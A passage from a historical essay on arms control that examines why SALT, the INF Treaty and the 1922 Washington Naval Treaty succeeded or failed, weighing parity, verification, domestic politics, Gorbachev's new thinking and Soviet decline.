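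The treaty was in trouble well before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979. In late summer, a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba interrupted the Senate's work. In November, the Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty by only nine votes to six, short of the two-thirds it would need on the floor. On 3 January 1980, after the invasion, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. The invasion ended any immediate chance of ratification, but it is far from clear that Carter could otherwise have found 67 votes.

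### Did parity decide the timing?

Strategic parity means rough equality between two states' long-range nuclear forces. The lack of it offers a simple explanation for the refusals of the 1960s, because a government that is behind has good reason to reject a freeze and keep building. ICBM counts show how quickly the balance changed. The figures for 1967 to 1972 come partly from FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and those for 1964 are rough estimates.

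| Year | American ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | State of the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | About 800 | About 200 | Moscow rejects a freeze |
| 1967 | 1,054 | About 700 | Kosygin puts off talks |
| 1969 | 1,054 | About 1,000 | SALT opens |
| 1972 | 1,054 | About 1,600 | SALT I |
| 1979 | 1,054 | 1,398 | SALT II signed |

In 1964 a freeze would have left Moscow with one missile for every four American ones. Cutting both forces by 30 percent would have kept that ratio, with 560 American missiles to 140 Soviet ones. By waiting five years, Moscow could negotiate as an equal.

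Washington had to accept parity too. In March 1967 General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping American superiority, while McNamara doubted that anyone could meaningfully define it. A year later the Joint Chiefs still made overall numerical superiority a condition of any agreement, and Moscow could never have accepted that.

Parity therefore explains the change between 1964 and 1972 better than bipolarity does, but it explains later events less well. The two forces were still roughly equal in 1979, when SALT II stalled, and in 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out of talks in Geneva. The Soviet build-up that made Moscow willing to negotiate also alarmed American senators, who doubted that parity would last. The 1963 test ban also shows that unequal powers could agree when the treaty did not fix the size of their forces.

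### Could each side check the other?

When Baruch and Eisenhower made their proposals, neither country had satellites. The United States recovered its first usable photographs from orbit in August 1960, and in 1963 Khrushchev remarked that both countries could now use satellites to photograph each other. According to an American list of possible arms control measures from about the start of Johnson's presidency, published by the Office of the Historian, "our own means of surveillance" might be enough to verify cuts in strategic arms and a ban on missile defences.

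Even so, Washington included on-site inspections in its 1964 freeze proposal. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin hinted that something might be possible without them but made no counter-offer. In March 1967, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Joint Chiefs still had reservations about relying on satellites. The administration first tried to obtain extra safeguards and did not decide until August 1968 that it could accept an agreement without inspectors.

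Eight years passed between the first photographs and the decision to rely on them. Satellites made SALT I practical, but officials still had to accept some uncertainty. Monitoring and tolerance for uncertainty also shaped a smaller agreement, on nuclear testing. In 1963 the Americans and British wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban, and Moscow would accept no more than three. The three governments settled for banning tests above ground and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

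Verification became harder again in 1979, when the United States lost listening posts in Iran after the revolution there. The posts had monitored Soviet missile tests, and some senators doubted that other equipment could replace them in time. But the United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, so the loss explains only part of the opposition to SALT II.

### Cost, ideas and protest

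The cost of weapons gave both governments a reason to negotiate in nearly every period. At Glassboro, Kosygin told Johnson that Soviet agencies were pressing him for more money for peaceful projects, but he still declined to set a date for talks. American defence spending fell from about 10 percent of GDP in 1955 to about 9 percent in 1968 and about 6.5 percent by 1972. If the overall burden had decided the matter, Washington would have been keener to limit arms in the earlier years. Cost mattered more for particular weapons, especially the Safeguard missile defences, which Congress did not want to pay for.

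Ideas fit the timing somewhat better. Around 1960 a group of American scholars and scientists began to treat arms control as a way to make deterrence safer without waiting for general disarmament. Many of them wrote for *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*. Schelling contributed, as did Kissinger, who negotiated SALT I a decade later. The editor thought nobody could have assembled such a collection a year earlier. The physicist Jerome Wiesner wrote in the foreword that each superpower was running an arms race with itself, because every advance it made soon forced it to work on the next.

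These ideas had little effect until both governments shared them. In February 1967 Kosygin told reporters that missile defences saved lives and did not cause an arms race. McNamara shocked him at Glassboro by claiming that offensive weapons were cheaper than defences. By 1971 Soviet negotiators took a different view, which helps to explain the ABM Treaty. But people who used the same terms could still disagree about what a good treaty looked like. James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, also argued in terms of strategic stability, and he used the idea to reject compromises that Kissinger considered negotiable.

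Public protest has the weakest link to the timing of arms control. Fear of fallout helped to produce the 1963 test ban, and residents who did not want nuclear interceptors near their homes helped to turn Congress against missile defence in 1969. But the largest American demonstration drew up to a million people in New York in June 1982, yet the Geneva talks collapsed the following year. Protest could still press a reluctant government to negotiate. Sokov notes that when the Reagan administration tried to pause arms control in the early 1980s, opposition was so strong that talks resumed, though at first without much success.

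### Domestic coalitions

Sokov attributes détente to an overstretched United States facing a Soviet Union keen to consolidate its gains. Both trends later reversed, which can also explain why détente ended. Brezhnev also had to manage opponents at home, and Sokov recalls that Brezhnev confronted his own military over the Vladivostok terms.

The table compares these conditions across the main attempts. The entries are rough judgements, and "partly" sometimes means a condition held in only one of the two countries.

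| Attempt | Parity | Checks from outside | Pressure to save money | Shared theory of stability | Strong protest | Support in both governments and legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946: failed | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Open Skies, 1955: failed | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Test ban, 1963: succeeded | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Freeze, 1964: failed | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
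| Glassboro, 1967: failed | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Planned talks, 1968: delayed | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| SALT I, 1972: succeeded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| SALT II, 1979: no ratification | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Geneva talks, 1981–83: failed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

Domestic support matches the results best, but partly because ratification is itself a domestic decision. The argument is circular unless the evidence of support predates the result. For SALT II it does, since the Senate passed Jackson's amendment seven years before Carter signed the treaty. The evidence is much weaker for the Soviet Union, which had no independent legislature and where historians have seen fewer of the records.

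Domestic opposition did not end restraint altogether, either. SALT II never became binding because Carter lacked the Senate support to ratify it, but both countries observed its limits on launchers for several years.

### The structural realist's reply

A structural realist can accept all this and still defend bipolarity as an explanation. On this view, having two dominant powers made agreement possible, while parity, satellites and politics determined when it happened. Waltz distinguished causes that permit an event from causes that bring it about. Sokov's account combines the two in this way, citing both bipolarity and domestic trends.

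The realist might also treat parity as part of bipolarity. If a bipolar world requires two roughly equal powers, then bipolarity in long-range missiles was not complete until the late 1960s, and SALT began soon after. This explains the failures before 1968 quite well, but not those of 1979 and 1983, when both countries had large and roughly equal forces.

The weakness of this reply is that it fits almost any start date for arms control. If SALT had begun in 1964 or 1980, a realist could still say that bipolarity had permitted it. Testing the reply requires comparing pairs of powers with larger groups. It would be wrong if three comparable powers, in otherwise similar conditions, limited their main weapons as readily as two.

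Soviet records could also count against the reply, which assumes that Moscow could agree on force levels with Washington alone. If Politburo papers showed that leaders repeatedly rejected acceptable American terms because of China, Britain or France, then the superpowers would not have had the freedom bipolarity is supposed to provide. If the papers showed instead that those countries rarely affected force levels, the realist's case would be stronger, though other causes would still have to explain the changes of 1968 and 1979.

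## Was the INF Treaty the work of Gorbachev's ideas or of Soviet decline?

For much of the 1980s, British and French missiles were an obstacle to a US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), chiefly missiles that could cross Europe but not the Atlantic. Britain and France were not part of the negotiations, but Moscow wanted to keep enough of its own missiles to match their forces. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, dropped that demand in October 1986. He and President Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and Britain and France kept all their weapons.

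The same two superpowers had failed to agree in 1983. By 1987 the Soviet Union had a new leader with different ideas about security, its economic problems had worsened, and American missiles were deployed in Western Europe. Scholars still disagree about which of these changes mattered most.

### From the SS-20 to the Soviet walkout

In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three independently targetable warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. SALT had not limited missiles of this range. Vitaly Kataev, a Soviet defence-industry official, later said that the defence minister and a few party secretaries had chosen the SS-20 by themselves. According to Savranskaya and Blanton in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, the missile factories pushed for it and nobody consulted outside experts.

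Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, feared that the Soviet SS-20 missile would separate Europe's security from America's. If the Soviet Union used it against West Germany, an American president might hesitate to answer with long-range missiles because that would put American cities at risk. Barton explains in *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies?* that British officials thought NATO lacked a credible option between battlefield nuclear weapons and all-out nuclear war, whether or not the SS-20 existed. Removing the SS-20 would therefore solve the problem as Schmidt saw it, but the British thought NATO needed new missiles of its own whatever Moscow did.

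In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles from late 1983, and to offer Moscow negotiations in the meantime. On 18 November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which he would cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Moscow would have had to destroy existing missiles in return for the cancellation of a planned deployment. Some of the American officials who drafted the offer expected Moscow to refuse.

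In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a private compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. It would have allowed each superpower 75 launchers in Europe, ruled out the Pershing II and left British and French forces out of the count. Both governments rejected it. In March 1983 Reagan offered an interim agreement with equal numbers above zero, partly because Britain and other allies had told him that the zero option looked unachievable. The first American missiles arrived that November, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

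### Why British and French missiles could block a deal

Zubenko (2025), in *Beyond the Bilateral*, lists Soviet offers to cut the SS-20s facing Europe from 243 to 178 or 162 if the United States deployed nothing. The lower figure equaled the total number of British and French missiles: 64 on British submarines, 80 on French submarines and 18 in French silos. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, so 162 of them would have carried 486.

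The two governments had incompatible ideas of equality. NATO insisted on equal limits for the superpowers, while Moscow wanted as many missiles as the United States, Britain and France had together. Both conditions could be met only if Britain and France had no missiles, but they had 162. If the United States had none, the Soviet total would have been zero under NATO's rule and 162 under Moscow's. If Washington had then deployed 162 missiles to catch up, Moscow could have asked for 324.

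Britain and France refused to have their nuclear forces counted in the US–Soviet talks. Their arsenals were far smaller than the superpowers', and both countries were modernising them. Britain also depended on American help, and in March 1982 Reagan promised to sell it the Trident II submarine missile. A treaty that restricted such transfers could have undermined the British deterrent without mentioning it. François Mitterrand, the French president, objected in 1983 that two foreign countries would be deciding about French submarine missiles in talks that left out their own submarines.

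The British government was so wary of joining the talks that in 1982 it rejected its Moscow ambassador's suggestion that British and Soviet experts compare missile figures. It relied on the United States to keep British weapons out of the negotiations. In return, as Barton shows, it publicly supported a zero option that many British officials privately hoped would never happen.

It is less certain whether Moscow's worry was sincere. According to *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), Soviet leaders told Schmidt in July 1980 that British and French forces would not be part of the talks. Moscow demanded their inclusion soon afterwards, but Kvitsinsky was willing to set the demand aside in 1982. Zubenko concludes that Moscow probably used it as leverage. The demand let Soviet leaders blame two of America's allies for the deadlock and encouraged Western Europeans to do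 the same.

### Reykjavik and the untying of the package

The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power, alongside negotiations on long-range weapons and on space. The Soviet Union especially wanted to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space. In October Gorbachev offered Britain and France direct talks about their forces, but neither wanted such talks.

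In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The first stage would halve the superpowers' long-range weapons and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Britain, France and China would join from 1990 by freezing their arsenals. British diplomats in Moscow dismissed much of the plan as propaganda, but noticed that he had apparently accepted the zero option for Europe and no longer asked to keep SS-20s as compensation.

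Three days before the Reykjavik summit in Iceland, Gorbachev told the Politburo that he might make concessions on intermediate-range missiles and on British and French weapons, according to the Soviet record summarised in *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006). American officials expected only to prepare for a later summit and were not ready for his offer. According to a British minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1986), Gorbachev and Reagan provisionally agreed on 11 and 12 October 1986 to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States.

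But Gorbachev would sign only if Reagan confined SDI research to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Reagan complained in the US State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that Moscow had taken "a major step backward" by tying every nuclear agreement to SDI.

Four months later, Gorbachev separated INF from the rest of the package. Soviet scientists had told him that decoys and extra warheads could cheaply defeat SDI even if it worked. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, also urged him to stop letting SDI hold up other agreements. On 25 February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued in a memorandum that Gorbachev needed an INF agreement soon if he wanted a treaty on long-range weapons before Reagan left office. The Politburo approved the change the next day, and Gorbachev announced it on 28 February.

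The table follows the Soviet position through these years.

| Date | British and French forces | Soviet missiles in Asia | Link to missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Moscow keeps 162 SS-20s to match them | No agreed limit | SDI not yet announced |
| January 1986 | Britain and France freeze their forces; no American transfers to them | Outside the first stage | Ban on space weapons |
| October 1986 | Left out | 100 warheads | SDI confined to laboratories |
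| February 1987 | Left out | 100 warheads | Dropped |
| July 1987 | Left out | None | Dropped |

### What the treaty abolished

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and gave the two countries three years to destroy them.

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (over 1,000 km) | 889 | 677 |
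| Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, with the Soviet Union destroying more than two for every American one. The difference in warheads was even greater, since the 654 Soviet SS-20s alone could carry 1,962. But the treaty did not cover missiles on aircraft or ships, and each country could remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles. Gassert and colleagues estimate that the missiles made up only 3 or 4 percent of the world's nuclear arsenals.

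The INF Treaty allowed inspectors to visit declared bases, count missiles and watch the missiles being destroyed. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. SALT, which relied on satellite monitoring, had never required this. In March 1987 Moscow had proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but Washington was unwilling to allow that on its own territory.

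The missiles in Asia took longer to settle. The SS-20 was mobile, so the Soviet Union could have moved missiles from Siberia to Europe in a crisis. Reagan first leaned towards eliminating the missiles only in Europe, but Japan and several European allies objected, and in February 1986 he went back to demanding a worldwide agreement. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev cut the Asian allowance to 100 warheads, enough for 33 SS-20s. In July 1987 he gave up those too, which made cheating easier to detect because inspectors no longer had to tell permitted SS-20s from forbidden ones.

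Gorbachev asked nothing of China in return, although China had missiles that could reach Soviet territory and the Asian SS-20s could reach China. Some Soviet officers disliked leaving East Asia out of the treaty. But Gorbachev was already trying to improve relations with Beijing, and the Soviet Union had plenty of other nuclear weapons that could strike China.

### The case for new thinking

New thinking was Gorbachev's doctrine that security must be mutual and that a state needs only enough forces to be secure. A larger force could leave the Soviet Union less safe if it frightened Western Europeans into accepting American missiles, as the Soviet SS-20 missiles had.

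Several political scientists have traced these ideas to contacts across the Iron Curtain. Matthew Evangelista emphasised networks of scientists who had met for years at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons and other gatherings. In the summer of 1986, American scientists installed earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site with the help of Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev. Soviet officials could see from this that foreign monitors on their territory did no great harm.

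Thomas Risse-Kappen traced the idea of common security partly to Western European social democrats and peace researchers. He argued that advocates of even a good idea need access to people with power. The highly centralised Soviet state could adopt an idea quickly once its leader was convinced. Jeffrey Checkel examined the Moscow research institutes where specialists had developed such ideas before 1985. In his account, the specialists needed both a leader who was looking for new answers and promoters such as Yakovlev, who had directed one of the institutes.

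The Soviet records support parts of this account. When Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, visited Moscow in March 1987, she told Gorbachev that Europeans remembered the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 and felt threatened by the Soviet army. He repeated her point in several Politburo discussions of military doctrine.

New thinking best explains why Gorbachev stopped counting British and French missiles. The forces had not shrunk, and London was planning to replace Polaris with the far more capable Trident, but his estimate of the danger had changed. In 1987 he told his defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, "There will be no war with Britain or France," according to a Politburo record that Zubenko quotes. He added that removing the medium-range missiles would change nothing. Older doctrine could have supported the second remark, since thousands of long-range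 Soviet warheads would still deter both countries. Moscow also reserved the right to bring up British and French forces again in later talks.

Ideas are least needed to explain why the Soviet Union traded its SS-20s for the Pershing IIs. Gorbachev called the American missiles "a gun pressed to our temple". Soviet officials feared that they could strike command centres around Moscow within minutes, though American experts doubted that they had the range. Several generals with conventional views of security wanted them gone. The January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons came from Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and the General Staff, not from Gorbachev's reformers. Its drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, and that the Soviet advantage in tanks and troops would count for more if they accepted.

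The General Staff had its own reasons to doubt the value of nuclear weapons in Europe. Its plans called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a radioactive battlefield could not advance even 50, and that most of them would die. Some of the learning therefore began inside the Soviet military well before Gorbachev. Historians can't yet say how far it spread, because the General Staff's archives remain closed.

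### The case for decline

The American international relations scholars Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have made the best-known argument that Soviet leaders changed their ideas because their material position was deteriorating. Growth had slowed since the 1970s. The armed forces took perhaps 15 to 20 percent of national output, several times the American share, and Moscow was also paying for allies in Eastern Europe, a war in Afghanistan and client states elsewhere. Western companies were spreading production and research across borders, and the Soviet economy was largely cut off from this. Brooks and Wohlforth see Gorbachev's "new thinking" as mostly a sensible response to these pressures.

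In January 1986, Anatoly Chernyaev, who soon became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary that reviving the country required freeing it from the burden of the arms race. The Politburo also discussed Afghanistan on the day it separated INF from the rest of the arms control package. *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 26 February 1987 (Excerpt)*, published by the UMD Digital Archive, records Gorbachev calling the expenses of aid "enormous" but justified if they solve the Afghan problem. This shows that he was concerned about the cost of empire, but not that he would make any concession to reduce it.

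Soviet decline explains fairly well why Gorbachev untied the package. A leader with plenty of time and money could have waited for Reagan's successor. Gorbachev wanted deep cuts in long-range weapons soon, and Yakovlev persuaded him that a smaller treaty was the quickest way to get them. But the argument in the memorandum was about American politics, and the Soviet economy explains at most why Gorbachev was in a hurry.

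The concession hardest to explain by cost was giving up the Oka, a short-range missile that NATO called the SS-23. The Soviet Union had only recently deployed it, and destroying all 239 was expensive. Officially the Oka had a range of 400 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum. When George Shultz, the American secretary of state, visited Moscow in April 1987, he warned that the United States would deploy a similar missile in Europe if the treaty did not cover the Oka. Gorbachev gave way. He and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had not invited Akhromeyev, who opposed the concession, to that part of the meeting. Savranskaya and Blanton report that Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced him at the end of May, after a young West German flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square.

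Giving up the Oka missile was a less generous concession than its defenders claimed. A Soviet paper from October 1987 put its real range at up to 600 kilometres in a modified version, which would have brought it within the range the treaty covered. The paper recommended not telling the Americans, which also fits poorly with a new era of trust.

The treaty as a whole also saved little money, because the Soviet Union had already paid for most of the missiles it destroyed. Brooks and Wohlforth could answer that its value lay in better relations with the West, which would make larger savings possible later. They still need to explain the timing, because the economy was already stagnating when Soviet leaders built up the SS-20 force and when they walked out of the talks in 1983. It may have taken time, and the deaths of three elderly leaders between 1982 and 1985, for the stagnation to affect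 policy.

### Western missiles and Reagan's aims

Supporters of a tougher Western policy argue that NATO won by carrying out its threat to deploy new missiles. Before 1983 Moscow could hope that protests would stop the deployment without its having to give up the SS-20s. Once the Pershing IIs had arrived, it could get them removed only by offering something in return. This convincingly explains why Gorbachev accepted a European zero that Brezhnev had refused.

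At first, however, pressure led only to the walkout, and Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador, thought Reagan's belligerence had made Moscow more stubborn. Pressure also does not explain the inspection offer well, because American demands might have forced Gorbachev to accept intrusive inspections, but not to propose more of them than Washington wanted.

SDI is hard to fit into the same argument. If fear of SDI had driven Moscow to an INF agreement, Gorbachev should have kept the two linked, since that was his best means of stopping the programme. He dropped the link as his fear was fading. A missile defence race might still have alarmed him because of its cost, but his scientists were telling him that countermeasures would be cheap.

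Reagan's own aims explain the main American concession, the destruction of the Pershing II and cruise missiles. Thatcher and many American officials wanted to keep some of them even if the Soviets gave up their SS-20s. But Reagan disliked nuclear deterrence and took the idea of abolition seriously. He overruled officials who wanted to call Gorbachev's 1986 plan a publicity stunt. Shultz told his own arms control staff that the president thought eliminating nuclear weapons was "a hell of a good idea". By 1987 Reagan also needed a success, because the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran and illegal aid to Nicaraguan rebels, had badly damaged his presidency.

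But Reagan's hopes for abolition explain little about the Soviet decision to untie the package. He refused to restrict SDI in October and offered no new restriction in February. The National Security Archive (2019) reviewed the Soviet documents and found that Moscow had changed its position substantially to meet American demands, first by untying the package and then by giving up the Oka. The final terms depended mostly on Gorbachev moving towards Reagan's proposal, though Reagan also had to be willing to accept it.

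Given the pressure on the Soviet Union and its decline, any competent Soviet leader in 1987 would probably have wanted to negotiate. It is less clear that any leader would have accepted unequal cuts, foreign inspectors and no compensation for British and French nuclear forces, over the defence minister's objections. Gorbachev's beliefs seem to have mattered a great deal in his decision to accept those terms.

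Even so, his beliefs had not replaced older ways of counting weapons and concessions. The day after the signing, Akhromeyev and Nitze met in Washington to discuss long-range weapons. According to the American record, published by the Office of the Historian, Akhromeyev insisted on equality and said there could be "no one way traffic" in concessions.

### Lebow's criticism and Waltz's reply

Lebow (1994), in *The long peace, the end of the cold war, and the failure of realism*, argues that realism failed to account for one of the most important events of its time, the Soviet Union's decision to give up its empire and its role as a leading superpower. He writes that realist theories of the international system did not address this, and that realists tried to explain it with theories about individual states only after it had happened. He also rejects the idea that the structure of the system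 determines how states behave. In his view, leaders who fear the consequences of international anarchy can act deliberately to change their relations, and states can escape the security dilemma.

The INF Treaty supports Lebow in one respect. The Soviet Union made nearly opposite choices in 1983 and 1987, although in both years it faced the same main rival and had no world government to protect it. Decline can't fully explain the difference, since a weakening state may just as well keep its weapons. Shultz told his staff that the Soviet Union was a superpower only because of its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. That gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to keep them.

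Waltz answered such critics in 2000 by distinguishing changes in the international system from changes of the system. New weapons or a fall in the number of great powers can greatly alter how states behave, but states still have to look after their own security, so realism still applies. Waltz also maintained that the Cold War had ended only when the world stopped being bipolar, as his theory led him to expect.

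The distinction protects realism as a general theory, but it doesn't help explain the INF Treaty. If big changes within the system can happen at any time, realists can't use the theory to predict when a superpower will let foreign inspectors into its missile bases. Waltz's claim about the end of the Cold War also fits the dates badly. The treaty came four years before the Soviet Union dissolved, when Waltz and most other scholars still considered it one of two poles. A realist could reply that the structure was already changing as the Soviet economy weakened, but this is the argument about decline again and has the same problems.

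Lebow's alternative has a similar weakness. In 1984, few people who stressed the power of ideas predicted Gorbachev's policies either, and influential ideas are easy to identify once a leader has acted on them. Politburo records help because they show what Gorbachev argued before the outcome was known, but not whether he would have listened to the same advisers if the economy had been growing quickly.

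### A bold treaty with a weakening superpower

The Soviet Union's economic decline was clearer than any decline in its nuclear arms. Its warhead stockpile had kept growing into the 1980s, so the nuclear balance remained bipolar while the economic one became more lopsided. The INF Treaty, the boldest agreement of the Cold War, therefore came when the Soviet Union was struggling to sustain the rivalry. This counts against the idea that arms control works best when two equally confident powers are in a stable balance. The Soviet nuclear arsenal may still have helped, because it was large enough for Gorbachev to give up 1,846 missiles without losing the ability to retaliate.

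The number of parties mattered in a more practical way, because Britain and France delayed the treaty but could not veto it. If their consent had been necessary, the treaty might well have failed, since Thatcher had serious misgivings and André Giraud, the French defence minister, called the proposals a "European Munich". Thatcher publicly accepted the proposals in May 1987, but only once it was clear that Reagan would go ahead.

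Other countries influenced the result. Japan helped to make the treaty global, and West Germany agreed to give up its own Pershing IA missiles, whose nuclear warheads belonged to the United States. Five European countries that hosted American missiles also had to admit Soviet inspectors. These governments had much less power over the treaty than they would have had as full parties, which supports the modest claim that having only two parties helped. The two-party treaty also left China free to build the kind of missile that the superpowers had renounced, which became one of the American complaints before the treaty ended in 2019.

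## Have more than two powers ever agreed to limit their arms?

Yes, and the clearest example is the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed on 6 February 1922, fifty years before SALT I. It limited their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, which most admirals then thought would decide any war at sea. The tonnages below come from the official text at the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry.

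| Country | Capital-ship tonnage | Ratio | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 31% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 31% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 18% |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10% |

Histories often give the ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, although 175,000 tons is exactly a third of 525,000, which makes the last two figures 1.67.

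The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that arms control does not require exactly two parties. All five governments that signed it gave up battleship programmes that mattered to them, though the naval balance among them was not bipolar. The two largest navies had 61 percent of the permitted tonnage, and Japan had three-fifths as much as either of them. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 99 percent of the world's nuclear warheads in 1970.

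### Bargaining over the ratio

Five countries make ten pairs, but setting one tonnage for each country settles all ten ratios. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, simplified the bargaining further by opening the conference with a detailed plan. He proposed that everyone stop building and that the ratio follow the strength of the existing fleets, including ships under construction. The delegates could then argue about one set of numbers instead of several rival ones.

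Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, and Hughes offered 60. The difference mattered to Japanese planners because they assumed that an attacking fleet had to be about 1.5 times the size of the defending one. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 percent, slightly below that threshold, but 1.67 times the size at 60 percent, which was above it.

American codebreakers helped Hughes judge how hard he could press. Herbert Yardley's secret bureau, later known as the Black Chamber, was reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams. On 2 December 1921 his staff decoded a message that Tokyo had sent four days earlier. According to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, the message authorised the Japanese delegates to accept 5:5:3 if pressed. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan gave way about a week later.

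The article's author warns that Yardley's story "may be only 80 percent true". The US National Security Agency's *The Black Chamber* (2021) describes the decoded messages as of mixed importance, since some arrived after newspapers had printed the same information, but credits them with helping to bring Japan to its minimum position. The codebreaking can help explain why Japan settled for 60 percent, but not why there was a treaty, because Tokyo had already decided that it preferred 60 percent to no agreement.

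In return, the United States gave up its right to fortify Guam, which it had planned to turn into a forward naval base, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. That meant an American fleet would have to cross most of the Pacific without a strong base near Japan, which made the lower ratio less dangerous for Japan. Japan also could not have won a shipbuilding race against the much richer United States. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

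Japan's refusal to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship, caused a separate dispute. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped more of its older ships, the United States completed two battleships that were nearly finished, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. The concession to Japan had reopened the bargain for the other two countries, much as the theory of larger negotiations predicts, but the three governments could still settle it by adjusting which ships each would keep, scrap or build.

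France was harder to satisfy. Its delegates asked for 350,000 tons, twice what they eventually accepted. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* attributes their change of mind partly to concessions on cruisers and submarines.

The conference also had to deal with the danger of coalitions. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and under the new limits their combined fleets would have totaled 840,000 tons against America's 525,000. A separate treaty signed during the conference replaced their alliance with a promise by Britain, Japan, France and the United States to consult one another. Without this change, Washington would have had much less reason to accept equality with Britain.

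### The ships left out and Japan's departure

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and put no limit on destroyers or submarines. The navies soon competed to build cruisers of the largest permitted size. SALT I had a similar effect half a century later, when it limited launchers but left both countries free to add warheads.

Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, notes that the naval treaties between the wars had no body to carry them out, so each government did everything itself. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, which made this less of a problem.

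In London in 1930, five powers agreed to lay down no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Only the United States, Britain and Japan also accepted limits on their total tonnage of smaller ships. France and Italy did not, because they could not agree on the ratio between their own navies. The number of parties weakened the agreement here, since a dispute between the two smallest navies kept both outside limits that the three largest had accepted.

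Many Japanese officers had never accepted the 60 percent ratio. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overruled the naval staff to accept the London terms, and that November an ultranationalist shot him. Japan invaded Manchuria the next year, and opponents of the treaties gained control of the navy. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. It then demanded equality with Britain and the United States, but neither would agree. The treaty expired at the end of 1936. Britain, France and the United States had signed a new one that March. It limited the size and guns of individual ships, as NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows, but not the size of fleets.

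Domestic politics explains this failure better than the number of parties does. The same five powers had kept the battleship limits through the 1920s, and the biggest change since then was in who governed Japan and what they wanted. But Japan's departure was more damaging because the agreement had several parties, and none of the others could safely stay within a fixed total while Japan built freely.

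Lippert rates the treaty's success at only 0.4 out of 1, partly because Italy later went to war with France and Britain. Preventing a later war is a demanding test for a treaty about battleships. The treaty still limited them for about 13 years, longer than SALT I lasted but less than half as long as the ABM or INF treaties.

Governments could use an unequal ratio again. Such a ratio is easiest to agree on when it is based on existing forces and the weaker power gets some compensation. It is hard to keep once the weaker power grows stronger or gains leaders who regard inequality as an insult.

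### Twenty-two states in two blocs

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, limited non-nuclear weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Its 22 signatories were 16 NATO members and six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The negotiators set equal ceilings for the two alliances and left each alliance to divide its share among its members. They therefore used a single one-to-one ratio between the alliances instead of a separate ratio for each of the 96 pairs of states from opposing alliances.

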